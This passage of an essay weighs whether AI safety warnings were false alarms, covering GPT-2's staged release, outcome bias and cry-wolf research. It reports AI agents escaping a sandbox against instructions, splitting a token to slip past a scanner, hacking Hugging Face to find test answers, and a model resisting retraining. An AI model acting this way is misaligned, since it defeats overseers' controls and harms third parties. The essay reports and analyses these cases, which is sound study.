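Other companies also delayed or limited their releases. AI21 Labs, an Israeli firm, thought OpenAI had overstated the danger of fake news but followed OpenAI's release policy out of respect for colleagues who had "thought hard about these issues". Hugging Face, otherwise committed to open publication, held back its larger model. NVIDIA trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 and published only the code. Cameron attributed that decision to fear of bad publicity.

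### What Jack Clark concluded five years later

Clark (2024), who had by then moved to Anthropic, looked back on the episode in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released far later. The misuses he and his colleagues had thought imminent took longer to arrive than they expected and, up to 2024, were less significant.

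He also thinks they were wrong about who would misuse the technology. They had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with it, but few organisations have as much skill and money as OpenAI. Misuse spread once companies had built interfaces that anyone could use. In his view, the most disruptive use, which wasn't on the list, was mass-producing poor-quality text to make money online.

Clark also regrets that the staff ran too few experiments. They had warned about impersonation without testing whether GPT-2 was any good at it, which made it harder for outsiders to trust their reasoning. The study of fake news articles was an exception, and he thinks it helped. One of Shevlane's interviews supports this criticism. Cameron recalled a colleague warning him in April 2019 that the team had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about the larger models.

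Clark concluded that people who understand a technology may foresee how it will be used, but have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and with how much damage. He had come to prefer a few policies that would be sensible in many possible futures to ones that depend on "a very confident risk model", and he disagreed with proposals to license AI developers or pause development worldwide. He still supported the 2019 announcement's request that governments monitor what AI systems can do, and he accepted that strong regulation might become necessary if models kept improving as he expected.

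Clark's account is unusually direct evidence of how an apparent false alarm can affect the person who raised it. He became more sceptical of confident warnings, including his own. But he is only one person, and he gives other reasons for changing his mind, such as the difficulty of taking power back from governments once they have it.

### Four verdicts

Showing that the fear of GPT-2 was unfounded would require evidence that wrongdoers had easy access to the full model for a good while, that they made little use of it, and that somebody was looking closely enough to notice if they did. They had easy access from late August 2019, when the Brown students published their copy. Clark's account suggests that they made little use of it, since he places most of the misuse with later systems, but he was recalling a release he had worked on, not reporting a survey of misuse. OpenAI's November statement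 is even weaker evidence about the full model, because the company had only just released it. Many fake reviews or spam messages would also leave no sign of which program had written them.

The case that GPT-2 itself did little harm is still fairly strong. OpenAI's staff said in February that it usually took several attempts to get a good passage, and that the model did badly on technical subjects. A spammer who has to read all the output and discard half of it saves less labour than the warning implied. If the warning was about this one model, it was probably a false alarm.

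A kinder judgment is that OpenAI was right but early. This is justified only if the misuses on the list later appeared in roughly the form and on roughly the scale the staff expected. Clark confirms that they appeared, but he thinks he and his colleagues were wrong about their scale and severity, at least as of 2024. The warning also gave no date or probability, so it could hardly be proved wrong, and the staff deserve only modest credit for foreseeing the misuses.

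Whether the caution was reasonable depends on what people knew in February 2019, and judging it by what happened later would be outcome bias. The staff had a model that wrote better than any they had seen, remembered the disinformation in two recent American elections, and had little idea what would happen next. A delay would do little harm and could be ended at any time, whereas nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Miles Brundage, who helped write the May update, still defended the decision in 2025, when OpenAI had begun to describe it differently.

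This defence is weakest on how much good a delay could do. A delay is harder to justify if other groups are going to publish copies anyway. OpenAI knew in February that others could copy GPT-2, but it didn't publish an estimate of how likely misuse was or how much of it a delay would prevent. A short delay was easy to justify on what the staff knew, but each further month needed more evidence because more groups could make the delay pointless by publishing copies.

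The last claim is that the delay was useful in itself. Testing it would require comparing 2019 as it happened with a 2019 in which OpenAI published everything in February. The Brown students' copy allows a rough version of that comparison. It was online for almost eleven weeks before OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Criminals eager for such a model might have left some sign by then, so the months of delay before August may not have prevented much. But eleven weeks is a short time, and the students released their copy quietly because Google wanted to avoid bad press. A full release in February, at the height of the publicity, would have reached far more people.

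Replication also complicates the comparison, because the delay changed how other groups behaved. Clark suspects that fewer people would have copied GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it, since some of them wanted to prove the company wrong. Leahy said that the mystery around the model was part of its appeal. Zellers and the Brown students built their own versions partly because they couldn't get OpenAI's. But AI21 Labs and Hugging Face kept models back because OpenAI had. Since the delay led some groups to copy GPT-2 and others to hold back their own models, nobody knows how many would have published a comparable model, or when, if OpenAI had never held GPT-2 back.

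Falling training costs limited what any delay could achieve. Clark doubled a public estimate to put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at $100,000, and estimated that by 2024 it had fallen to a few hundred dollars. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put it at about $20. Even a perfectly coordinated delay would have lasted a few years at most. Stability AI had far less time. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how the company tried to stage the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the model leaked after 12 days.

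The delay was arguably more useful as practice for later models. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and other groups, held a dinner about when to publish risky research. A senior figure from another large lab left wanting to explore adding a check for malicious uses to the lab's review of papers. By early 2020 Google and Microsoft had each withheld a large language model at least partly because of its risks, according to Shevlane. He couldn't interview the researchers involved, so OpenAI's influence on those decisions is largely an inference.

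The evidence from inside OpenAI is more direct. The company kept acting on its policy staff's concerns through two years of ridicule from other researchers. It offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an interface that let customers use the model without downloading it, and a member of the policy team told Shevlane that this followed up on "unfinished business from GPT-2". In 2021 OpenAI staged the release of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, for much the same reasons as GPT-2's.

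## Why are some later AI warnings remembered as false?

OpenAI's policy staff thought of the GPT-3 interface as a precaution, but some of their colleagues thought it was dangerous. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the safety team noticed that GPT-3 was good at writing code and worried that such a program might rewrite itself and override human control. OpenAI opened the interface in June 2020 anyway. The safety team kept asking for tighter controls and was mostly overruled, and Dario Amodei, a senior researcher who shared its concerns, left to found Anthropic.

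OpenAI took the step that the team had warned against, and GPT-3 never rewrote itself in the years that followed, so the warning was a false alarm as a claim about GPT-3. A more ordinary harm did follow, when people generated sexual material about children with a product that the start-up Latitude had built on GPT-3. The guide's retelling of Hao's story doesn't include how likely the team thought the takeover was. Most people who look back on a warning similarly know how things turned out but little about what the warner knew.

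### How the ending changes the judgment

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. Students gave the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. They had all the information the doctor had, so the death gave them no reason to think worse of the decision. Across all the matched cases, students rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher after a success. Of the eight students asked whether they should take the outcome into account, seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

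Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the situation of a lab that delays a release. Forty students rated a man's choice between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. When he took the $200 and learned that the gamble would have lost, they rated his choice 15.1. When he learned that it would have won, they rated it 9.3, although he had made the same choice for the same reasons. A lab that holds a model back is also choosing the safer option. If a rival then releases a similar model and nothing bad happens, people will probably think less of the delay and of whoever asked for it. Baron and Hershey did not test warnings, so this is an inference.

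Their first experiment was small, but the result has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. One likely reason for the larger gap is that each person saw only one ending, as a manager does when thinking back to an old warning. The students in 1988 saw both endings, and many repeated their earlier answer from memory.

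Judging a decision by its outcome can be sensible. Baron and Hershey point out that the outcome is informative when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A newspaper reader who has never seen a lab's test results can reasonably treat a year without incident as weak evidence that the results weren't very alarming. An executive who read those results before the release has much less justification for drawing that inference.

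Knowing how something ended can also change how likely that ending seems to have been. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, gave students in Israel a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. Students who didn't know the ending put the chance of a British victory at 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at 57%. Fischhoff falsely told another group that the Gurkhas had won, and they put the chance of that ending at 38%, compared with 21% among students who didn't know the ending. In all 24 such comparisons, across four different stories, people who believed an ending had happened thought it more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. They also differed on which facts mattered. For example, those who believed the British had won put more weight on the British officers' having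 learned caution after early defeats.

On average, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an attack at 5%, which means odds of 19 to 1 that the release will pass without one. If a quiet release doubles those odds in a colleague's mind, he will think the chance of an attack was only 2.6%. In the invented example of the lab, delaying the release for a filter that stops half of all attacks was worthwhile only if the chance of an attack was above 4%, so he would now think the delay had never made sense.

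This probably overstates the effect. Fischhoff found that people changed their estimates less when they had expected the outcome, and most people expect a release to go without incident. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists one successful replication of his experiment, with 890 participants, and two failures. Outcome bias is the better-supported explanation of why people think badly of someone who warned about a release that then went without incident.

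Sometimes disaster is avoided only by luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students and NASA employees and contractors rate the manager of a project whose mission succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who heard about near misses felt safer and chose riskier options than people who didn't, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

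A near miss should raise the standing of someone who gave a warning, since it shows that the danger was real. But if colleagues see the near miss as a success, it will count against the person who gave the warning. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people became more careful if they thought of a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and less careful if they thought of it as a disaster that didn't happen.

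### The year-2000 bug

The best-known warning that people may have misjudged in this way was about the Y2K bug. For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. In the 1990s people warned that banks, hospitals and power grids could fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Programmers spent years correcting old software, at enormous cost. A centre backed by the United Nations tracked how ready each country was, and the United States and Russia worked together so that a glitch in a missile warning system would not start a war. There were few serious failures that night, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real.

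Sceptics of the Y2K warnings have a good argument, because countries such as Italy and South Korea spent far less on repairs and did about as well. This may be partly because they relied less on old software and bought programs that companies elsewhere had already fixed. Even so, the comparison suggests that other countries wasted some of the money they spent. But the bug was real. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, that still had it got the ages of pregnant women wrong, and more than 150 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. On balance, the repairs appear to have averted real harm in important systems, while the warnings exaggerated the danger elsewhere.

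Many officials had also stopped expecting a disaster before the date arrived, because the repairs had gone well. The public was slower to hear this, and many people therefore took the quiet night as proof against a forecast that the experts had already dropped.

Engineers could prove that the Y2K bug existed by setting a computer's clock forward and watching the program fail. Safety staff have no such test for whether criminals would misuse a model.

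### Three more recent warnings

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models had. Filters blocked help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security guarded the model against theft. Anthropic added these protections because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not concluded that it was. In one of the company's trials, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* describes a similar precaution that OpenAI took with its ChatGPT agent that July.

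Nobody has publicly tied a biological attack to Opus 4, but this is weak evidence that the warning was false, because such attacks are very rare and the filters were in place from the first day. Anthropic's claim was also about the limits of its own evidence, which a year without a known attack can't refute. A large trial might have shown that the unprotected model was safe, but newer models replaced Opus 4 within months, so there was soon little reason to pay for one. Whether the warning was correct is unresolved and may stay that way. The drawbacks of the filters are easier to see, because biologists notice when a filter blocks a harmless question.

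Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos in April 2026. It said the model could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and it gave access only to selected companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could make repairs first. Evidence supported the claim about the model's ability. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also had the model attack a simulated company network that nobody was defending, and it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

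It is harder to tell whether the restricted release averted harm. Attackers can no longer use the flaws that developers repaired, and each repair is the same kind of evidence as a corrected date in an old program. The repairs probably averted some harm, but nobody can yet say how much. The security start-up AISLE reported that small, freely available models could recognise some of the same flaws when researchers showed them the right piece of code. If attackers could have found the flaws without Mythos, withholding it prevented less harm.

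The last case began as a series of near misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff let a new model work alone for long periods. They told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the test it was taking said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. Another time, a scanner stopped the model from using a password-like token, so it split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them later.

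After these incidents, OpenAI suspended internal access to the model, built a monitor that follows a model's whole course of action, and tested it on past cases before letting staff use the model again. It also drew the more comfortable conclusion that the experience had confirmed the value of iterative deployment, which means learning about risks by releasing models in steps.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, after other OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were taking a test of hacking skill and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Reuters, quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, dated the escape to 9 July and the attack to 11 July.

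Early reports, such as Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, described a single rogue agent. In August the research institute METR published an independent review, which found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

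In late May, before the Hugging Face breach, an internal OpenAI team noticed that models were reaching the open internet from their sandbox, and an alert in June did not stop the test, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

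The warning that agents would get around their restrictions was therefore correct, and the first accounts of the attack were too mild. Some experts still see no cause for panic. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told DLN News (2026) that the skills that let models attack computers also help people defend them. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport thinks that talk of "swarms" makes a fairly mundane kind of software sound sinister. His *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* explains how that software works. Both points concern how frightened people should be, but neither gives a reason to doubt that the agents broke out. The attack doesn't settle larger claims about AI permanently escaping human control, and these agents were hacking because OpenAI had set them a hacking test.

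OpenAI's safety team was wrong about GPT-3 in 2020, but it was right that a model's skill with code could help it get past human controls. The agents of 2026 did this by exploiting flaws in the software around them, not by rewriting themselves as the team had feared. Someone who stopped following the issue in 2021 would remember only the mistake about GPT-3.

### A search for failed predictions

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He thought people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Soon afterwards a writer who thinks AI could cause human extinction looked for specific predictions by safety advocates that had proved wrong.

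The writer first checked several published accusations, including Roose's, and found that none cited such a prediction. Critics often pointed to three texts from 2023: the open letter asking for a six-month pause in training, a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, and an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI. None gave a date for a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2023 that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be proved wrong before 2043.

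The writer then asked on Twitter for examples, and judged that no reply met the standard. The closest was a 2023 report by The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. It proposed strict rules for models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, on the grounds that they might threaten humanity if their goals were badly wrong. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit for anyone to download. The writer called the limit a mistake but not a failed prediction, because asking for rules is different from saying that disaster will follow without them. Someone else said that the protest group StopAI had once claimed that every model above 10²³ operations risked extinction, but later deleted the claim. The writer couldn't confirm this.

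The method had weaknesses. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them already shared the writer's views. The writer also set the standard and judged the entries. The bigger problem is the standard, which leaves out most of the warnings that could fairly lower listeners' trust in the people who gave them. For example, a warning that models above a certain size might threaten humanity is a claim about risk, and each such model that turns out to be harmless is slight evidence against it.

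The search gives some reason to think that public predictions of catastrophe that were clear, dated and proved wrong are rare. It doesn't show how often safety staff have been wrong inside labs, where their warnings are usually private. The essay's writer concludes that if no AI capable of taking power from humanity has appeared within ten years, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

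### Taking the blame for other people's claims

Roose was talking about advocates, and most of the people in the writer's search did not work at AI companies. But "AI safety" is the usual name for both a public movement and a job, so an analyst at a lab who gave a 5% chance that criminals would misuse a model can get the same reputation as a protester who wanted every large model deleted.

Journalists and social media users can also make a claim sound stronger than its author intended, as they did with GPT-2. Late in 2024, researchers published an experiment in which a Claude model resisted being retrained. One of the researchers complained that a popular Twitter account had made it sound as if they had caught the model trying to escape during real use, though another reader thought the post was a fair summary. Anyone who believed the dramatic version and later learned that it happened in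 an experiment might well blame the researchers.

Executives are a third source of confusion, which is awkward for staff because a chief executive speaks for the whole company. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes how the heads of both companies spent September 2026 warning of alarming scenarios in essays and posts and at the United Nations. When Jacob Coxon called for a pause in development as he left Anthropic, the companies used his post to advertise their own safety work.

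People who have worked on AI risks disagree about which matter most. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI in war. If the extinction warnings come to look foolish, she could lose credibility along with the people she was criticising.

We can only infer how much this harms staff inside a lab. Executives know who wrote which memo, so they should be able to tell an analyst from a protester more easily than the public can. Confusing the two probably harms staff more when they need outsiders, such as regulators or journalists, to believe them.

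### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics of OpenAI said in 2019 that its fears about GPT-2 were advertising. The charge is more serious now that the companies are worth so much more. The Associated Press reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when their chief executives called their own models dangerous. As with GPT-2, a warning about a model's power also promotes the model, and investors now hear it too. By issuing such a warning, a company can also present itself as the careful one, influence the rules that its rivals will have to follow, and draw attention away from complaints about data centres or surveillance.

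The public can get a distorted picture of AI risks even if nobody lies. Safety staff may sincerely report twenty risks, for example, and the company may publicise only the three that make its product look impressive. SuperSummary's guide to Hao's book says it hardly matters whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believed his models were dangerous, since the danger gave him a convenient reason to keep research secret.

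Suppose a company would announce a danger 90% of the time when its model was dangerous and 60% of the time when it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, an announcement should then multiply a listener's estimate of the odds of danger by only 1.5. If the company would make the announcement either way, the listener learns nothing about the danger from it.

An AI company's warning about all advanced AI also covers its competitors' models, and it helps whichever company seems most careful. This weakens the reply that companies rarely frighten customers about their own products. When Thomas Edison stirred up fear of alternating current in the 1880s, he was targeting a competitor's system.

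A better reply is that the companies give something up. Anthropic kept Mythos from most of its customers, and OpenAI's spokesperson reminded the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Suppose a company would withhold a dangerous product half the time, but a safe one only 5% of the time. Learning that it withheld a product should then multiply our odds that the product is dangerous by ten. This reasoning holds only if the sacrifice is real, and a brief pause may be a small one for a company about to raise billions of dollars.

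The strongest evidence against the charge comes from people whom the companies don't control. Some sceptics told DLN News that even the disclosure of the July attack served OpenAI's interests. If OpenAI had been exaggerating to impress investors, an outside review should have found a smaller incident than first reported, but METR found hundreds of attacking agents where people had believed there were one or two. Hugging Face, the victim, had also reported the break-in before OpenAI seems to have known that its own models were responsible.

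Outsiders have good reason to discount a chief executive's speech, but much less reason to discount a finding that others have checked. Private warnings are also harder to dismiss as publicity, because no customer or investor will read an analyst's memo asking her managers to postpone a launch. Her managers may still suspect that she wants more staff or a bigger budget, but they can look at her test results.

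## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

In experiments, false alarms usually make people a little less willing to act on the next warning. Field studies of this "cry wolf" effect have had mixed results, and a survey of more than 4,000 people found no sign of it. None of this research took place in an AI lab, so we can only infer how it applies to safety staff. An executive who can look at test results doesn't have to rely only on the reputation of the person giving the warning. Most of the research concerns people with less information, such as a student taking advice from a computer program or a family that hears a siren.

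The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz shaped the debate with his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers that a painful electric shock was coming and then cancelled it. According to the science magazine Nautilus, he found that every false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy.

In the 1990s James Bliss and colleagues found that people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as they think it is right, so if they think it is right 60% of the time, they respond about 60% of the time. This can be very wasteful. In Roulston and Smith's version of the boy who cried wolf, turning out costs the villagers $60, and staying home when there is a wolf costs them $600. Suppose a quarter of the boy's alarms are true. Over 100 alarms, villagers who always turn out spend $6,000, and villagers who never do lose $15,000. Villagers who turn out for a random quarter of the alarms lose about $12,750, because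 they are usually at home when the wolf comes.

### Salting the roads

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that varied the number of false alarms and recorded what people did. Each participant played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiment in full and reports that 388 students took part and that the analysis covered 354 of them.

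On each of 60 simulated nights, a student saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to spend $1,000 on salt. An unsalted road that froze cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. Most students also received advice from a computer program. Depending on the group, the program recommended salt when the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Some students at each level also saw the probability of frost.

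| Chance of frost at which the program recommended salt | Recommendations in 60 nights | False alarms | Frosts with no recommendation | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares the choices of students who received advice with those of students who didn't. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

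Students with the most false alarms trusted the program least and made the worst decisions, as the fable of the boy who cried wolf predicts. But students with the fewest false alarms, who reported the most trust, ignored the advice altogether. LeClerc suspects that the frosts the program had missed put them off. People can evidently say they trust an adviser, even a software one, without following its advice.

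Among students who saw only the advice, those whose program waited for a 30% chance of frost got slightly fewer false alarms than the 20% group, but the two groups did not differ significantly in trust, compliance or decision quality. Showing the probability of frost helped more. In the 20% group, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected cost of a night's decision from about $1,050 to $991, almost half of the way to the best possible figure of $920. Trust also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83, but that difference could have been due to chance.

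The experiment was a weak test of the cry wolf effect because nobody received advice with a good record. Even the most cautious program was wrong in more than half of its recommendations. Raising the threshold also replaced false alarms with misses, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

Probabilities can also discourage people from acting on low risks. In LeClerc's earlier experiments with the same task, students who saw a chance of frost of roughly 17% to 23% salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, even though salting was worth the money. They apparently took the low number to mean that they didn't need to act. A safety researcher who honestly puts the chance of a disaster at 5% may fail to persuade some people who would have acted on a vaguer warning.

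### Why flat advice loses more credibility

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared advice with probabilities more directly. They divided 240 students into eight groups of 30, and each student played 100 rounds of a game. In each round, the student could either pay a fixed cost (25 tokens in half the groups, 75 in the others) or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of a loss changed from round to round and averaged 50%.

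At each cost, one group knew only that average, a second saw the exact probability for the round, a third was told to "take the cost" or "take the risk", and a fourth received both the probability and the advice. The advice was always the choice that would earn more on average.

A student who knows only that losses happen half the time should buy protection if it costs 25 and go without it if it costs 75. Bolton and Katok call this choice the status quo action. A forecast is useful when it gives the student reason to do the opposite. The table shows how often students made the better choice in rounds with such a forecast.

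| Better choice in that round | Average only | Advice | Probability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 75: pay, against the status quo | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| Cost 75: gamble, as usual | 77% | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| Cost 25: gamble, against the status quo | 28% | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| Cost 25: pay, as usual | 70% | 87% | 78% | 83% |

Advice worked best when it matched what students would probably have done anyway. They ignored advice to do something else about a third of the time, far more often than students who saw the probability did.

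Past errors explain part of the difference. In Bolton and Katok's statistical model, each earlier forecast that had pointed to the wrong choice lowered the odds that a student would follow the next forecast when it went against the status quo. At any given stage of the game, the odds fell by about 9% for students with advice alone and 5% for students who saw probabilities. These errors included losses after advice to gamble, so the model measures the effect of mistakes in general, not just false alarms.

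Bolton and Katok's explanation is that flat advice conveys more certainty than the adviser has. A student who follows advice to pay and then sees there would have been no loss may conclude that the adviser was wrong. But a student who was shown an 80% chance of a loss already knows that about one such round in five will bring no loss. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcano warnings, similarly argues that compliance falls most when people treat alerts as yes-or-no predictions.

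Students who lost faith in the forecasts went back to the status quo, so errors had little effect on whether they followed advice that agreed with it. At an AI lab, the status quo is presumably to release a model on schedule. If executives behave like these students, a few false alarms would make them less willing to accept the safety team's objections to a release, but wouldn't affect their willingness to accept its approval.

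Giving both the advice and the probability captured most of the benefit of each. In a second study, with 118 students at another university, Bolton and Katok instead told some groups exactly how they had calculated the advice from the probability. The explanation slightly weakened the effect of past errors but didn't significantly increase the share of good choices.

### People can also forgive too much

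Students playing for small sums may not behave like the general public. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, recruited 2,000 British residents online for a game of ten imaginary seasons. A season of extreme weather wiped out a player's 500 points. Before each season, players saw a forecast giving the probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or higher, and said how much they would pay for protection.

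One group of players received accurate forecasts, and another received forecasts that often exaggerated the danger. False alarms occurred in 13% of the first nine seasons for the accurate group and 48% for the other. When a warning came in the tenth season, players with accurate forecasts offered an average of 330 points for protection, and players with exaggerated ones offered 305. This is a small cry wolf effect (0.2 standard deviations). The probability in the forecast influenced players more than their history of false alarms did.

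The drop was also much smaller than the record justified. Only about 42% of the exaggerated warnings had come true, against 75% of the accurate ones. A player using only that record to maximise average winnings would have offered about 160 points less, but the actual difference was 25. Nine seasons is too short a record to rely on entirely, and players also saw a new probability each time. Still, this result doesn't fit Katja Grace's complaint that people punish false alarms too heavily.

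A third group received forecasts that often understated the danger. In the tenth season, its members offered more than the group with accurate forecasts, both with a warning (349 points) and without one (202 points, compared with 170). Extreme seasons had caught them unprepared, and they no longer took a lack of warning as a sign of safety.

### Air traffic controllers

Professionals who deal with alarms every day may keep responding to them despite false ones. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records of 497 alerts, 47% of them false, at five air traffic control centres. These alerts warn controllers that two aircraft may soon come too close together. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to the true ones and no more likely to miss them.

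*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), the journal version, covers 495 alerts, with 28% to 58% of them false, depending on the centre. Controllers left more alerts unanswered where false ones were common, but there was no evidence that they were ignoring true alerts. Often they had redirected an aircraft before the alert went off. They were watching the same aircraft on their own screens, so they could judge each alert on its merits without relying much on the system's past accuracy.

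In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots in a simulator carried out a task like flying while a display warned of nearby traffic. As the warnings became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with fewer of them and did better at the flying task. Checking a doubtful warning took some of their limited attention away from the controls.

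Even experienced controllers can probably tolerate only so many false alarms. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a system covering part of West African airspace that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, 313 of which experts judged false. The controllers in the 2009 research could expect about half of their alerts to be real, so they might not keep their good habits if nearly all of them were false.

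### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false alarm ratios, using data on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is the most worrying evidence for the cry wolf effect, but it is indirect, because casualty records don't show whether the victims heard a warning or why they failed to take shelter.

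In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning in their county and asked what they had done in response. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The odds were about 18% lower for every 10 percentage points added to the ratio.

The same survey casts doubt on the obvious explanation, that people notice frequent false alarms and lose trust in warnings. Almost two thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 out of 10, although the true ratio in most areas was above 50%. The county's real ratio didn't predict their answers once other factors were taken into account. People may still have learned from experience without being able to put a number on it, or the counties may differ in some other way that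 affects how people respond. Trainor and colleagues advise significant caution about the result.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between false tornado alarms and ignoring later warnings. On average, about 87% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, but respondents guessed 39%. The actual false alarm rate predicted neither their guesses nor whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. One possible reason is that people who take shelter are more likely to remember that no tornado came.

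Lim and colleagues also asked people how false alarms affected them. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess them. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. But these are self-reports, and people may describe their own behavior too favorably.

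### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Bolton and Katok recorded choices, Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, and Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories and stated intentions. Experimenters can also assign false alarms at random, whereas counties with different false alarm ratios also differ in housing, wealth and weather. The experiments are therefore better evidence that false alarms can cause people to ignore warnings, while the field studies are better evidence about whether this matters much in ordinary life, where many other things influence the decision.

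The cause of a false alarm seems to matter too. In Trainor and colleagues' survey, 41% of respondents described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that didn't happen. Another 35% described it as a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them spoke of lies. LeClerc's review of earlier research mentions a study in which drivers who could tell what had set off a false alarm were more tolerant of it.

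Nautilus reports that in Carnation, Washington, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure went off by mistake eight times in four years. The first time, residents fled or prepared to die. On later occasions, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody else there. One resident said she would now wait and try to find out whether the danger was real. This closely resembles the fable of the boy who cried wolf, but it is one town's experience, and the director of its senior centre said the alarms had left her organisation better prepared. Residents could not see the dam for themselves, and the false alarms were inexcusable because no reasonable forecast lay behind them. A crew working on the warning system set off the first one by accident.

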